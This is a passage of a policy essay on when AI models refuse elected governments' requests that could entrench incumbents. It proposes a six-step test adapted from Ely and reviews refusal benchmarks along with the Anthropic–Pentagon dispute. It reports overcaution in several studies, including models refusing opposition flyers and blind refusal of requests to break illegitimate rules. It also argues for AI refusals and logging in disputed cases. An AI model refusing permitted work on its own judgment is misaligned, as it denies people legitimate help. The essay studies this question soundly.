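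But an AI's good character would be hard for others to verify, unlike its compliance with a rule such as equal district populations. If a virtuous AI refused a governing party's request, the party would reasonably suspect that the AI disliked its policies, and if the AI agreed to help, the opposition would suspect that it liked those policies. Virtuous people also disagree about whether prisoners should vote. The character approach seems better for noticing suspicious requests, and a published rule better for justifying a refusal.

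### Why not just obey the law?

In 2025 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argued for a simpler rule, "law-following AI", under which AI agents are loyal to the people they work for only within the limits of the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order even from a head of government.

The proposal has large advantages. Neither the AI nor the company that trains it needs a theory of democracy. Legislators whom voters can remove have written most of the rules, and courts settle disputes about them. If the AI refuses a minister's request, it can cite the statute. The proposal would also stop much entrenchment, because incumbents often break the law to stay in office. Falsifying a vote count and arresting an opponent on invented evidence, for example, are crimes in any democracy.

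Davidson and colleagues put following the law first among their rules for AI, but they don't think it is enough. Some acts that could enable a coup, such as building hidden loyalties into an AI system, are not illegal, so developers would have to prohibit them separately. In one of their scenarios, a company trains its AI to follow any legal instruction, and the AI later helps insert hidden loyalties because no law forbids it. In another, a military trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may also disagree about what the law is. An AI is also easier to mislead than a person who lives in the country and reads the news, because the people who deploy it can give it false accounts of recent events.

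The bigger problem with elected governments is that incumbents write the law, as Orbán's party did. An AI that followed the law in Budapest in 2011 would have drafted the electoral law, drawn the constituency map and listed the judges due for early retirement. It might have objected that the retirements broke European Union law, but the EU's highest court had not yet ruled on that.

If Magyar had won only a simple majority in 2026, the same AI would have refused to help him replace the Fidesz map without two-thirds of parliament. A rule that appears neutral between parties can therefore favour whichever party last had enough seats to rewrite the constitution.

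"The law" could be defined to include constitutional principles and human rights treaties, which a governing party can't rewrite alone. That helps, particularly in countries where courts still enforce them. But an AI would have to interpret a broad principle such as equal suffrage before using it to rule out a particular electoral map, and obeying the law was supposed to spare it such judgments. Legality works well as a minimum standard, so an AI should normally refuse to help an incumbent break the law. However, a request's lawfulness is weak evidence that it is ordinary policy.

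### How the rules compare with Ely's test

Some of these rules protect a channel of political change, some require only legality, and others appeal to a more general idea of what government is for. For each rule, the table gives the easiest way for an incumbent to comply and still become harder to remove.

| Rule | Proposed or adopted by | What it rests on | How an incumbent could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
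| Follow the law | Davidson and colleagues; O'Keefe and co-authors | Legality | Change the law first |
| Serve the institution's official purpose | Davidson and colleagues | Legitimacy | Work through the legislature |
| Do not serve a party's interests | Davidson and colleagues | Legitimacy, and partly fair competition | Give a public reason and keep quiet about the party |
| Do not circumvent elections or oversight | OpenAI | Channels of change | Hold elections under new rules |
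| Do not punish the lawful exercise of rights | OpenAI | Channels of change, as far as the law protects them | Make the conduct unlawful |
| Do not erode civic participation | OpenAI | Channels of change | Argue that the measure protects elections |

Ely's test would close several of these gaps, because the easy ways around the rules all depend on accepting the incumbent's own account. An observer who asks Ely's second and fourth questions discounts that account and expects the government to justify every part of the measure. Neither OpenAI's published rules nor the list from Davidson and colleagues requires a model to put the burden of justification on an official who asks for help with electoral rules, though a sentence or two would be enough to add that requirement.

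It would also take a commitment to keep the sentence there. OpenAI has announced five updates to the Model Spec since September 2025. Davidson and colleagues note that company policies are easier to remove than laws. The researchers put more hope in contracts, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. But it can press the supplier to change them, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed.

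Even a well-written rule usually applies to one request at a time. Davidson and colleagues note that much of the misuse they fear looks like legal activity such as lobbying, and that a pattern may appear only over many sessions. They want developers to log powerful users' requests and review them later, along with each user's official duties. In Hungary, one office could have asked an AI to draft the district map and another could have asked it to draft the judges' retirement ages, and each request would have looked routine.

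## How would the test sort actual requests from an elected government?

An office that asks an AI for a district map or a list of retiring judges will usually describe the job as routine, so the AI needs questions to ask about each request. The six below are adapted from Ely's and are only an illustration. No developer has adopted them, and different wording would change some of the verdicts.

### Six steps

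1. Does the act touch a channel of political change? The AI should look at what the finished work will do, whatever its subject. A speech about election law closes no channel, but a script that compares two databases may take people off the electoral roll. If the act touches no channel, the AI helps, unless some other principle forbids it.

2. Does it burden the government's opponents more than its supporters? Staying in office past the end of a term counts as a burden on opponents.

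3. Would the requester accept the act if the other party held office? This party-swap check stands in for Ely's demand for a very good reason. A party that wants to prevent fraud should still want to prevent it after losing power. A party that wants more seats won't want its rivals to have them.

4. Can the people who could vote before the act reverse it at the next election?

5. Has an independent body approved it? The requester must not control that body, and the body must have considered whether the act is fair to opponents. A finding that the act is lawful is weaker evidence.

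6. How much does the AI's help add? An aide can write a speech in an afternoon, but naming everyone in 50,000 photographs of a protest would take a large staff. The AI should count what all copies of the same model would add together.

Steps 2 and 3 show whether to suspect entrenchment, and step 4 shows how serious it would be. Approval at step 5 can reduce the suspicion. Step 6 helps decide how much a refusal would achieve. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because good scores on the other questions should not make a plan to cancel elections acceptable.

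*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses the term in its title only for a self-reinforcing order that people cannot meaningfully contest or reverse. The threshold at step 4 is deliberately lower, because an AI that waited for evidence of such an order would help with most of the actions leading to it.

### The party-swap check

The party-swap check is harder to use when both parties do the same thing. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *On Application for Stay* (2025), California's stated purpose in redrawing its districts was to counteract Texas. A Texas mapmaker can now truthfully say that he expects Democrats to do what he does. But the check is about whether he would think it fair when they do it, and he may expect it and still think it unfair. Both parties could also be happy with a system in which each protects its own seats at the voters' expense. So passing the check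 is only weak evidence that a measure is acceptable, though failing it is still good evidence against the measure.

An AI can also apply the check to itself by swapping the parties in the request and seeing whether its answer changes. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test with countries. They gave 24 models requests for help in gaining power or reducing somebody else's, then swapped the nationalities of the person asking and the person affected. They counted the prompts on which a model's verdict moved towards refusal (*b*) and away from it (*c*), and calculated (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*). A result of 0 means that the changes went both ways equally often, 1 means that they all went towards refusal, and −1 means that they all went away from it.

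When the researchers swapped two neutral countries, they found no bias beyond chance. When they swapped the American and Chinese sides, the average model leaned one way or the other by 0.14 more than chance would produce. The effect on overall refusal rates was small, at most 1.7 percentage points. A developer could run the same test with political party names before selling a model to a government, and publish the result.

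### Ten requests

| Request | Verdict | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech for an unpopular tax cut | Help | It closes no channel | High |
| Harsh welfare cut | Help | The next majority can restore the payments | High |
| District map designed to win seats | Refuse | The reason for it is how people vote | Fairly high, but no verdict on a map drawn in retaliation |
| Bulk voter-roll purge just before an election | Refuse, and offer individual checks | Wrongly removed voters may miss that election | Fairly high |
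| List of critical journalists with their tax records | Refuse | Only their criticism puts them on the list | High |
| Bill enlarging the highest court | None | The result depends on who fills the seats | None |
| Dismissal of election officials | Ask for cause and authorisation | Some officials deserve dismissal | Medium |
| Postponing an election in a flood | Help with a short local delay, refuse an open-ended national one | A fixed new date keeps the vote | High for these two, lower in between |
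| Tracking protest organisers | Refuse | It makes opposition dangerous | High |
| Plan to stay in office after losing an election | Refuse | It ends the voters' control | Very high |

The *speech* is an easy case because people who dislike the tax cut can answer it. Davidson and colleagues would keep government AI out of personal political campaigns, though, so a ministry's AI could explain the tax cut but should leave the minister's re-election leaflet to the party's own AI.

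Of the requests in the table that get help, the *welfare cut* may do by far the most damage. Some people may lose their homes before the next election, and a new government cannot give them back the lost years. It still gets help because voters can remove the people responsible and elect a government that restores the payments. The verdict would change if the ministry wanted to cut payments only in towns that had voted for the opposition.

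An AI can help draw a *district map* that follows stated criteria such as equal population, and can calculate how each party would have done under it. It should refuse to search for the map that wins one party the most seats, even though American law permits such a map. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Justice Alito voted to let Texas use its map while calling the motive partisan advantage "pure and simple". The Supreme Court's approval does not satisfy step 5, because the justices did not find the map fair to Democrats.

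California's reply is harder to sort. Voters approved it, and a Texas Democrat quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026) said the new maps in California and Virginia had "leveled the playing field". That may be right nationally, but Republicans in California lost representation because of what Republicans in Texas did. The procedure gives no verdict because step 2 does not specify whether to count opponents in one state or in the whole country.

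Keeping a *voter roll* accurate is normal work. It helps to prevent fraud and shortens queues at polling stations, according to the MIT Election Lab. The main problem is removing voters too close to an election. *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* (Wang, 2026) explains that American law requires states to finish systematic removals 90 days before a federal election, so that anyone removed by mistake has time to fix it. The rule covers 44 states and Washington, D.C. States may still remove people who have died or asked to leave the roll.

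In 2024, on the first day of that period, Virginia's governor ordered daily removals of people who had not verified their citizenship to the state's motor vehicle department. The programme removed some eligible voters. Several federal judges found that it probably broke the law, but the Supreme Court let it continue without giving a reason. Supporters of late removals argue that the 90-day rule doesn't protect noncitizens, and that in some states a wrongly removed voter can register again as late as election day. But more than half the country has no same-day registration, and a lawyer quoted by PBS warned that voters may not discover and correct such an error until after the election.

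An AI may not know which party the removed voters support, so step 2 is little use here. Step 4 is enough to decide the case, because these voters may miss the next election. The AI can refuse to produce the bulk list and offer to help staff investigate individual records instead.

A tax authority has good reasons to inspect journalists, but it can choose them by the same criteria it uses for everyone else. Selecting people by their criticism makes sense only if the criticism is the target. A list of reporters for issuing press passes would be fine.

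The test gives no verdict on the *court bill* because some governments enlarge courts to clear a backlog and others do it to capture the courts. The AI could draft the bill and suggest that the new seats stay empty until after the next election. A government that mainly wants more judges should be able to accept that, since it could still fill the seats if it won. Some versions of the request are easier to judge. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested models with a request for a court reform that would eliminate judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary". An AI should refuse that request because the requester has stated both the purpose and the intent to disguise it.

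*Election officials* can be corrupt or incompetent, and a rule against ever dismissing them would entrench them. The AI should ask what the officials did, who has the legal power to remove them and who will replace them. It should help a governor who can show that an independent commission approved the dismissals, but not one who wants to replace five county officials with party members three weeks before a vote.

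Portugal is a good example of how to handle a *flood*. According to International IDEA's *Portugal General Elections, January-February 2026*, deadly storms hit the country shortly before the second round of its presidential election on 8 February. André Ventura, the far-right runner-up, wanted to delay the whole vote by a week. Portuguese law did not allow that, and the electoral authority held that bad weather alone did not justify a postponement. But mayors could delay voting where people could not safely reach a polling station. Nineteen municipalities, with just over 31,000 registered voters, received permission to vote a week later.

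Ventura was not the incumbent, so a request for delay doesn't always come from a government trying to stay in office. A one-week national delay with a fixed date would have been a mild measure in a country whose law permitted it. The AI should be much more suspicious when the requested delay covers places that aren't flooded, or when nobody will name the new date.

*Protest organisers* often give the police their names when they apply to close a road, and an AI can help manage those applications. It can also help police investigate an organiser for a particular violent crime. Identifying all the organisers just because they organise protests is different, since it lets the government frighten or arrest the people who might replace it.

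The *lost vote* is the clearest case, although an AI still has to read the request carefully. A losing candidate may ask for a recount or take evidence of fraud to court, and the AI should help him do it. A government may ignore an advisory referendum, which may be a bad idea but leaves voters free to punish it. Nothing similar justifies a government's plan to stay in office after both the count and the courts have gone against it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, which probably prevented something worse. An AI in a commander's place should also refuse such orders.

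### Cruelty that keeps nobody in office

Suppose a government with a safe majority asks an AI to draft a law that bars a religious minority from public hospitals. The minority makes up half a per cent of the electorate, and its members split their votes between the parties much as everyone else does. They can still vote, protest and publish, and a later parliament could repeal the law in a day.

The law doesn't affect any channel of political change, so step 1 of the procedure allows the AI to help. That result is correct about entrenchment but is a terrible basis for deciding whether to draft the law. Under Ely's own theory, the law would be unacceptable because it reflects prejudice. The six steps leave prejudice out because, as Brest and Ackerman showed, nobody can identify it without making a moral judgment. If the AI should refuse this request, it therefore has to do so on moral grounds.

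Developers have written down some of those grounds. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a red line against persecution, and the company's national security principles also rule out support for genocide, crimes against humanity and "other gross violations of human rights". Both apply whether or not the government can lose the next election.

*Position* (2026) proposes another ground, a minimum standard based on the rule of law. Governments should apply rules predictably and to everyone, and an AI should not help them fabricate evidence or enforce the law selectively, even where such practices are normal. This would stop an AI from helping police fine only the minority for an offence that everybody commits. But *Position* acknowledges that the standard does not make every statute just. It would still allow an AI to help with the hospital law if officials applied that law consistently, so a principle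 about human rights is still necessary.

The AI should not call the hospital law entrenchment just to give a reason that sounds less political, because the law helps nobody stay in office. The ministry could truthfully say so, and the AI would have no answer. Used this way, the word would also soon cover every harsh policy, including the welfare cut. Ely's distinction does not resolve the difficult question of how cruel a policy must be before an AI refuses to help with it.

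Cruelty sometimes entrenches a government, for example when the government deports people who would have voted against it. Then both grounds apply, and the AI should give both.

### What the AI cannot see

Sorting real requests is harder than a table of verdicts makes it look, because a real request may leave out most of the context that each row provides.

The AI often does not know who is asking. An opposition lawyer may want a heavily biased district map to show a court how closely the government's map resembles it. A request to identify protest organisers may come from a police minister, or from a novelist writing about one. Hall gives the example of an official who wants to "optimize citizen engagement scoring", which could be ordinary administration or a way to punish dissent.

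The AI also may not see the other steps of a plan like Orbán's. The developer may not be able to piece them together afterwards either. Forethought notes that government contracts often require AI companies to retain no data. Somebody inside the state, such as an auditor or a parliamentary committee, would have to keep the records and read them together.

Finally, the AI may not know what a court has decided. The ruling that blocked Texas's map was in force only briefly, and the Supreme Court formally overturned it on 27 April 2026, The Texas Tribune reported. An AI whose information ended with the ruling against the map would have told Texas officials that their map was unlawful, and would soon have been wrong. The law on late voter-roll purges is unsettled. News From The States' *US Supreme Court to weigh last-minute purges of suspected noncitizen voters* (2026) reported on 4 December that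 the justices had not yet decided whether states may carry them out.

An AI with internet access can look up a court judgment, and any AI can ask to see one. It can also ask for the requester's legal authority and the name of the body that approved the plan. Officials may lie in reply, but if somebody keeps the records, the lie becomes evidence against them, and some officials will be less willing to put a false statement in writing than to give a vague instruction.

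### A million requests

These gaps will cause the AI to make mistakes, and the rarity of entrenchment makes them worse. Suppose governments send an AI a million requests, of which 100 would entrench somebody. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of those and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest.

It catches 95 of the 100 and misses 5, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 requests, which is 9,999. The AI therefore refuses 10,094 requests and is right about 95 of them, or 0.94 per cent. An official who receives a refusal can reasonably assume that it is a mistake.

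Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting hackers, because attacks are so rare. Better detection barely helps here either. If the AI caught all 100 entrenching requests, only 0.99 per cent of its refusals would be right. If it caught 95, it could wrongly refuse only about one legitimate request in 10,500 for half of its refusals to be right, and about one in 95,000 for nine in ten to be right.

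Current models may refuse more than 1 per cent of legitimate requests that mention power. Martorell and colleagues found that the average model refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the person asking gained power and nobody lost any. Across all the power-shifting requests in the study, the refusal rate ranged from 1.0 per cent for one model to 35.1 per cent for another. Most government requests are more routine than these and should be refused less often. But if the 3.1 per cent rate applied to all million requests, the AI would refuse about 31,000 legitimate ones.

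The first step of the procedure greatly reduces wrongful refusals. Suppose it sets aside 990,000 requests that touch no channel of political change, and the remaining 10,000 include all 100 that entrench. With the original error rates, the AI makes 95 correct refusals and 99 wrongful ones, so about half of its refusals are correct. If the rate of wrongful refusal is 3.1 per cent, just under a quarter are correct. This is the main reason to ask about channels before judging anybody's motives.

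How sure the AI should be before it refuses also depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a request entrenches someone, *H* the harm that a refusal would prevent, and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Refusing does more good than harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Without the first step, the AI wrongly refuses about 105 requests for each one it rightly refuses. Refusing is then worthwhile only if preventing one act of entrenchment outweighs about 105 wrongful refusals. That may well be true of a plan to jail the opposition's leaders before an election, but it is much less plausible for a slightly biased advisory board. *H* is also small if the government can easily get the same work done elsewhere, which is why the procedure includes a check on how much the AI adds. The AI should therefore refuse on less evidence when the act is severe and hard to reverse,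 and require much more when voters could soon undo it.

### Short of refusal

An AI has options between refusing a request and silently completing it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* reaches a similar conclusion about responding to hackers. It observes that acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and proposes policies built around waiting before responding.

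The mildest response is to help while stating a concern. Some models already do this. When Hall asked one of OpenAI's models for guidelines that would give less weight to the company's critics, the model wrote them but added an "important caution" about discriminating between viewpoints. Such a warning barely inconveniences a legitimate user, but it also does almost nothing to stop an illegitimate one, because the person who reads it is the one who wanted the work done.

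The warning would be more useful if it were specific and if the AI put it in the document, where colleagues, auditors and perhaps a court will find it. Officials will learn to skip warnings if most are baseless, and "this may raise fairness issues" is easy to skip. A note that a proposed map would have turned a tied vote into a two-to-one majority is harder to ignore, and the official can check it.

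The AI can also ask for authorisation. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring explicit approval from several people before AI models assist with research that could be either legitimate or dangerous. Their proposal concerns AI development, but it suits the dismissal of election officials at least as well. If each legitimate user needed ten minutes to supply an approval, resolving the 9,999 false alarms would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one employee's working year. Refusing those requests would leave 9,999 pieces of legitimate work undone. The requirement also involves another person, who may say no. It fails if the approvers all work for the requester, as they would have in Hungary.

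The AI could also do the work and log it for later review, as Davidson and colleagues propose. Forethought would like AI systems to automatically flag suspicious behaviour to bodies such as congressional committees. Later review suits a court bill, which parliament will debate for weeks, but not a voter purge a few days before an election, because the votes would be counted before the reviewer read the log.

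The AI then refuses outright only requests like the one for the journalists' tax records or the plan to ignore a lost election, where a warning is too weak and no approval could make the act fair. An AI that refuses should say so openly and give its reason. If it quietly does the job badly instead, an official whose request was legitimate won't know there is a refusal to appeal.

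## How do AI models respond to such requests now?

Since March 2026, researchers have tested dozens of models on political requests. The most cautious models nearly always refuse openly authoritarian requests. Models also refuse many people who want to criticise a government or get round an unjust rule. There is much less evidence on whether models can tell entrenchment from a harsh but ordinary policy.

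### Requests that would suit a dictator

Hall wrote 138 scenarios modelled on what authoritarian governments have done, such as mass surveillance and organised disinformation. Some concern companies instead, such as an AI developer that wants to use its customers' data to find and target its critics. The requests come at six levels of difficulty, starting with a plain statement of what the person wants.

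In March 2026 he put them to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Other AI models graded the answers out of 5, in rotation, so that no model graded itself. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as resistance, meaning the model refused or at least withheld the harmful part.

Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most of them. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. Compliance rose somewhat when the requests were worded euphemistically, and all five models complied with almost every request when only the surrounding computer code showed the work's purpose.

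The results for direct requests are reassuring about cases such as tracking protest organisers. GPT-5.4, for instance, refused to build a system that would identify organisers by facial recognition. The result for code is more worrying, because a lot of government work consists of small changes to existing systems. Hall had not yet checked the AI graders against human ones when he published, so small differences between models mean little. The difference between Claude and DeepSeek, however, is far too large for grading errors to explain.

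Later models have mostly done better. *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post, copied the test's public results on 20 July 2026, when the test covered 20 models and used 103 scenarios withheld from publication. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 85 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12 per cent. Grok improved from 25 per cent in version 4.20 to 66 per cent in version 4.5. The post's figures for the separate levels of difficulty are unreliable, because they show Llama 4 Maverick refusing every direct request while its overall score is zero.

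Fable 5 refused 91 per cent of a set of requests written to be authoritarian. The complaint in the same post that it "refuses 91% of requests" omits this qualification. The figure doesn't measure how often Fable 5 would refuse to draft a tax bill.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy", and a footnote credits Hall's test as the inspiration. The measure covers willing help with coups, election tampering, and politically motivated surveillance, censorship or intimidation by a government. It also covers the *autogolpe*, or self-coup, in which a leader who took office lawfully seizes powers that the office does not give him. One AI model acts out a situation with the model under test, and another grades the result on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic ran about 2,600 of these sessions per model, covering politics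 among other subjects.

Anthropic charts the scores for this measure and describes Opus 4.8's general susceptibility to misuse as "very low relative to prior comparable models". In his newsletter, Free Systems, Hall wrote that Opus 4.8 had improved on the measure and that Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to do better still. On the July leaderboard, though, Opus 4.8 scored 86.4 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 88.3 per cent, a difference of two scenarios out of 103, so the two models are probably about equal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties", a judgment about the model's overall behaviour.

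Hall also believes that Anthropic uses his test to train its models, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes in its footnote. If he is right, a better score may partly reflect practice on similar questions. He wants future scenarios kept secret for this reason. He also wants Google and OpenAI to adopt the test.

### Refusing a government's critics

A model that refused every political request would get full marks on a test like Hall's. It would also be useless to the opposition.

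The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* measured how often AI models refuse to help people criticise those in power. The Board is an independent body that rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 it asked ten models for, among other things, a protest flyer and a satirical poem criticising a leader or government. The requests covered ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against such criticism, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The models refused 34 per cent of the requests about the first group and 14 per cent of those about the second.

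The averages combine very different models. These are the refusal rates for eight of them:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and at least once it explained that it would not write one against any political leader. It then wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. Whatever the cause, this inconsistency clearly fails the party-swap check.

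Refusals like these can narrow a channel of political change. Unlike a government with press officers, a new opposition group may depend on AI for writing, translation and design. A single refusal is a small obstacle, because a determined organiser can write her own flyer or try Grok. But the same model runs inside many companies' products, so its refusals recur in all of them. Most of the models refused flyers more often than poems, so they were least helpful with the criticism most likely to bring people out to protest.

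Under Ely's presumption, a restriction like this needs a very good reason. Some models mentioned the danger to the people involved, which is real for somebody in Bangkok. But the Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia, where the flyers would be legal. A model could also address the danger by writing the flyer and warning the user.

The Board does not know why the models behaved as they did, but mentions biases in the training data and deliberate restrictions as possible causes. Foreign speech laws can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 also refused to write four of five flyers against Lai Ching-te, the elected president of Taiwan. Most of the restrictive governments in the study are not meaningfully elected. Turkey's government comes closest. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one.

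### Refusing people who face an illegitimate rule

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested 18 configurations of models from seven families on 1,290 invented cases in which someone asks for help breaking a rule. In some cases the rule was fair, and a good model should refuse. In the others the rule did not deserve obedience because whoever imposed it had no authority to, its content was unjust or absurd, officials applied it unfairly, or the person had a good enough reason to break it. One case concerned a journalist under authoritarian censorship.

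The models refused 75.4 per cent of requests to break rules that did not deserve obedience. They gave usable help with the other 24.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent when the rule was fair, so they did distinguish somewhat between the two kinds of rule. They helped most often, 32.9 per cent of the time, when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience but refused anyway. Some requests called for knowledge that might be dangerous in itself, but the models still refused 59.6 per cent of the requests that did not.

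These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. Pattison and colleagues excluded requests for help with a complaint or a legal challenge, and they counted replies that suggested those remedies as refusals. Such advice is often right in a country with independent courts, though it is much less useful where the government has chosen the judges. Only 24 of the cases involve a national government without legitimate authority, and many of the others are about landlords, employers and schools.

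Blind refusal could still help an incumbent who works through the law. Suppose a parliament wants to ban demonstrations within five kilometres of any public building. A model might draft the ban because drafting bills is routine work, then refuse to help people organise a march because the march would now be illegal. Both responses would help the government, even if neither was meant to favour it. The model could avoid this without helping anyone break the law if it refused to draft the ban and helped the organisers with every form of protest that is still legal.

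### What these tests leave out

Nearly all tests of how models respond to authoritarian requests use cases on which most people would agree. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), for example, uses 96 prompts, twelve each on subjects such as military coups, ethnic persecution and election manipulation. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) instead gives models questionnaires that psychologists developed to measure people's attitudes. It also gives them short stories and asks what they would do. A model that supports democracy in its answers may still be unable to judge a less clear request, such as one for help with a bill on judges' retirement ages.

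The power-shifting requests that Martorell and colleagues put to 24 models come closer. On average, the models refused 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power and 23.6 per cent of requests to gain power by taking it from someone else. The refusal rate for requests to take power rose from 13.8 per cent when the loser was one person to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

That still falls short of recognising entrenchment. A challenger who wants to unseat a minister and a minister who wants to keep the challenger off the ballot are both trying to take power from somebody. They differ in their means, which Martorell and colleagues deliberately left out of their requests. Ely would also have wanted much more suspicion of people who already hold power than the models showed. When the researchers varied whether the person asking was a newcomer, established or already dominant,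 the odds of refusal rose by a factor of only 1.36 with each step, and the effect was too weak to detect within any single type of request.

Their results also suggest that some models are generally more inclined to refuse. The models that refused the most power grabs also tended to refuse the most control requests, in which nobody's power changed. A high score on a test of flagrant requests may therefore come partly from overall caution. Anthropic measures unnecessary refusals separately and found fewer in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7, but that measure covers all kinds of requests.

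### A test of the distinction

A better test would vary how harsh a measure is separately from whether it entrenches anyone in power. The refusal rates below are invented to illustrate what such a test would show about two models.

| Kind of request | Example | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild ordinary policy | Shorter opening hours at tax offices | 1% | 1% |
| Harsh ordinary policy | No housing benefit for anyone under 30 | 55% | 4% |
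| Mild-looking entrenchment | Fewer polling stations in opposition towns | 10% | 80% |
| Flagrant entrenchment | Arresting opposition candidates | 98% | 98% |

Existing tests mostly use requests like those in the bottom row, and would rate the two models equally. But Model A is reacting to harshness, so it would obstruct an elected government's welfare policy but help the same government close the polling stations.

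The test should also include pairs of requests that differ in one relevant fact. For example, a ministry might ask for a bulk check of the electoral roll either eight months or three weeks before an election. A new retirement age might apply to every judge or exempt five whom the government likes. If the model gives the same answer to both versions, it has failed to account for the difference.

Each request should then be repeated with the parties swapped. Suppose a developer gives a model 400 requests, each tested once as coming from Republicans and once from Democrats, and the model refuses 12 only when Republicans ask and 4 only when Democrats do. The measure that Martorell and colleagues used for nationality gives (12 − 4)/(12 + 4) = 0.5, which looks like a strong bias. But the two refusal rates differ by only 2 percentage points, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance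 about 8 per cent of the time. The developer would need more pairs before drawing a conclusion. It should also have people compare the quality of the work without knowing which party asked for it, because a model can help both parties but do a worse job for one.

Real party names are necessary because a model's training data is full of opinions about real parties. But real parties also differ in how a law affects them, since the same identity law may keep more of one party's voters from voting than the other's. Running the test with invented parties as well would help to separate prejudice about a name from a reasonable response to the facts.

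Testing how models respond to such requests requires someone to decide which answers are correct. Pattison and colleagues kept only cases in which the injustice would be obvious to a moderate, impartial person, so they could not measure how models handle disputed cases. A test for government use could ask people from rival parties to label each request, and mark a refusal right or wrong only where they agree. Disputed measures, such as a ban on voting by prisoners, would stay in the test without a correct answer, and a model would lose marks on them only for treating the parties differently.

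Scoring should allow for more than refusal and compliance. A model that asks who authorised the dismissal of an election official has done better than one that refuses outright, and testers could then supply the authorisation and check whether the model helps. The results should give both error rates and the gap between them. In *Blind Refusal*, Grok 4 helped to break 58 per cent of the rules that did not deserve obedience and 33.5 per cent of those that did. Its gap of 24.5 points is wider than the average of about 20, but helping to break a third of the fair rules is still a poor result.

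Because entrenchment is so rare, the test also needs far more ordinary requests than alarming ones. If a model refuses none of 1,000 legitimate requests, its true rate of false refusal could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,500 would take about 31,500 legitimate requests without a refusal. These should come from the everyday work of ministries and parliaments, where they are plentiful. Such requests also look less like a test than a request to plan a coup does, which matters because Anthropic found "concerning hints" that Opus 4.8 can recognise when it is being evaluated.

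## By what authority would an AI apply the test?

Even if an AI model sorted every request correctly, a minister could still ask what right it has to refuse him. Waldron's similar objection to judges is that voters cannot remove them, and it applies however good their rulings are. An AI is further from voters than judges are, because politicians choose judges, whereas a company trains and sells the AI.

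### The Pentagon and two limits on Claude

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over a version of this question. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

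Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on autonomous weapons by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth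 accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

Most of the record counts against the veto charge. The limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model that the Department had installed. But Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A company that rules on exceptions during a military operation has something close to a veto over the uses it has restricted, as long as officials honour the contract.

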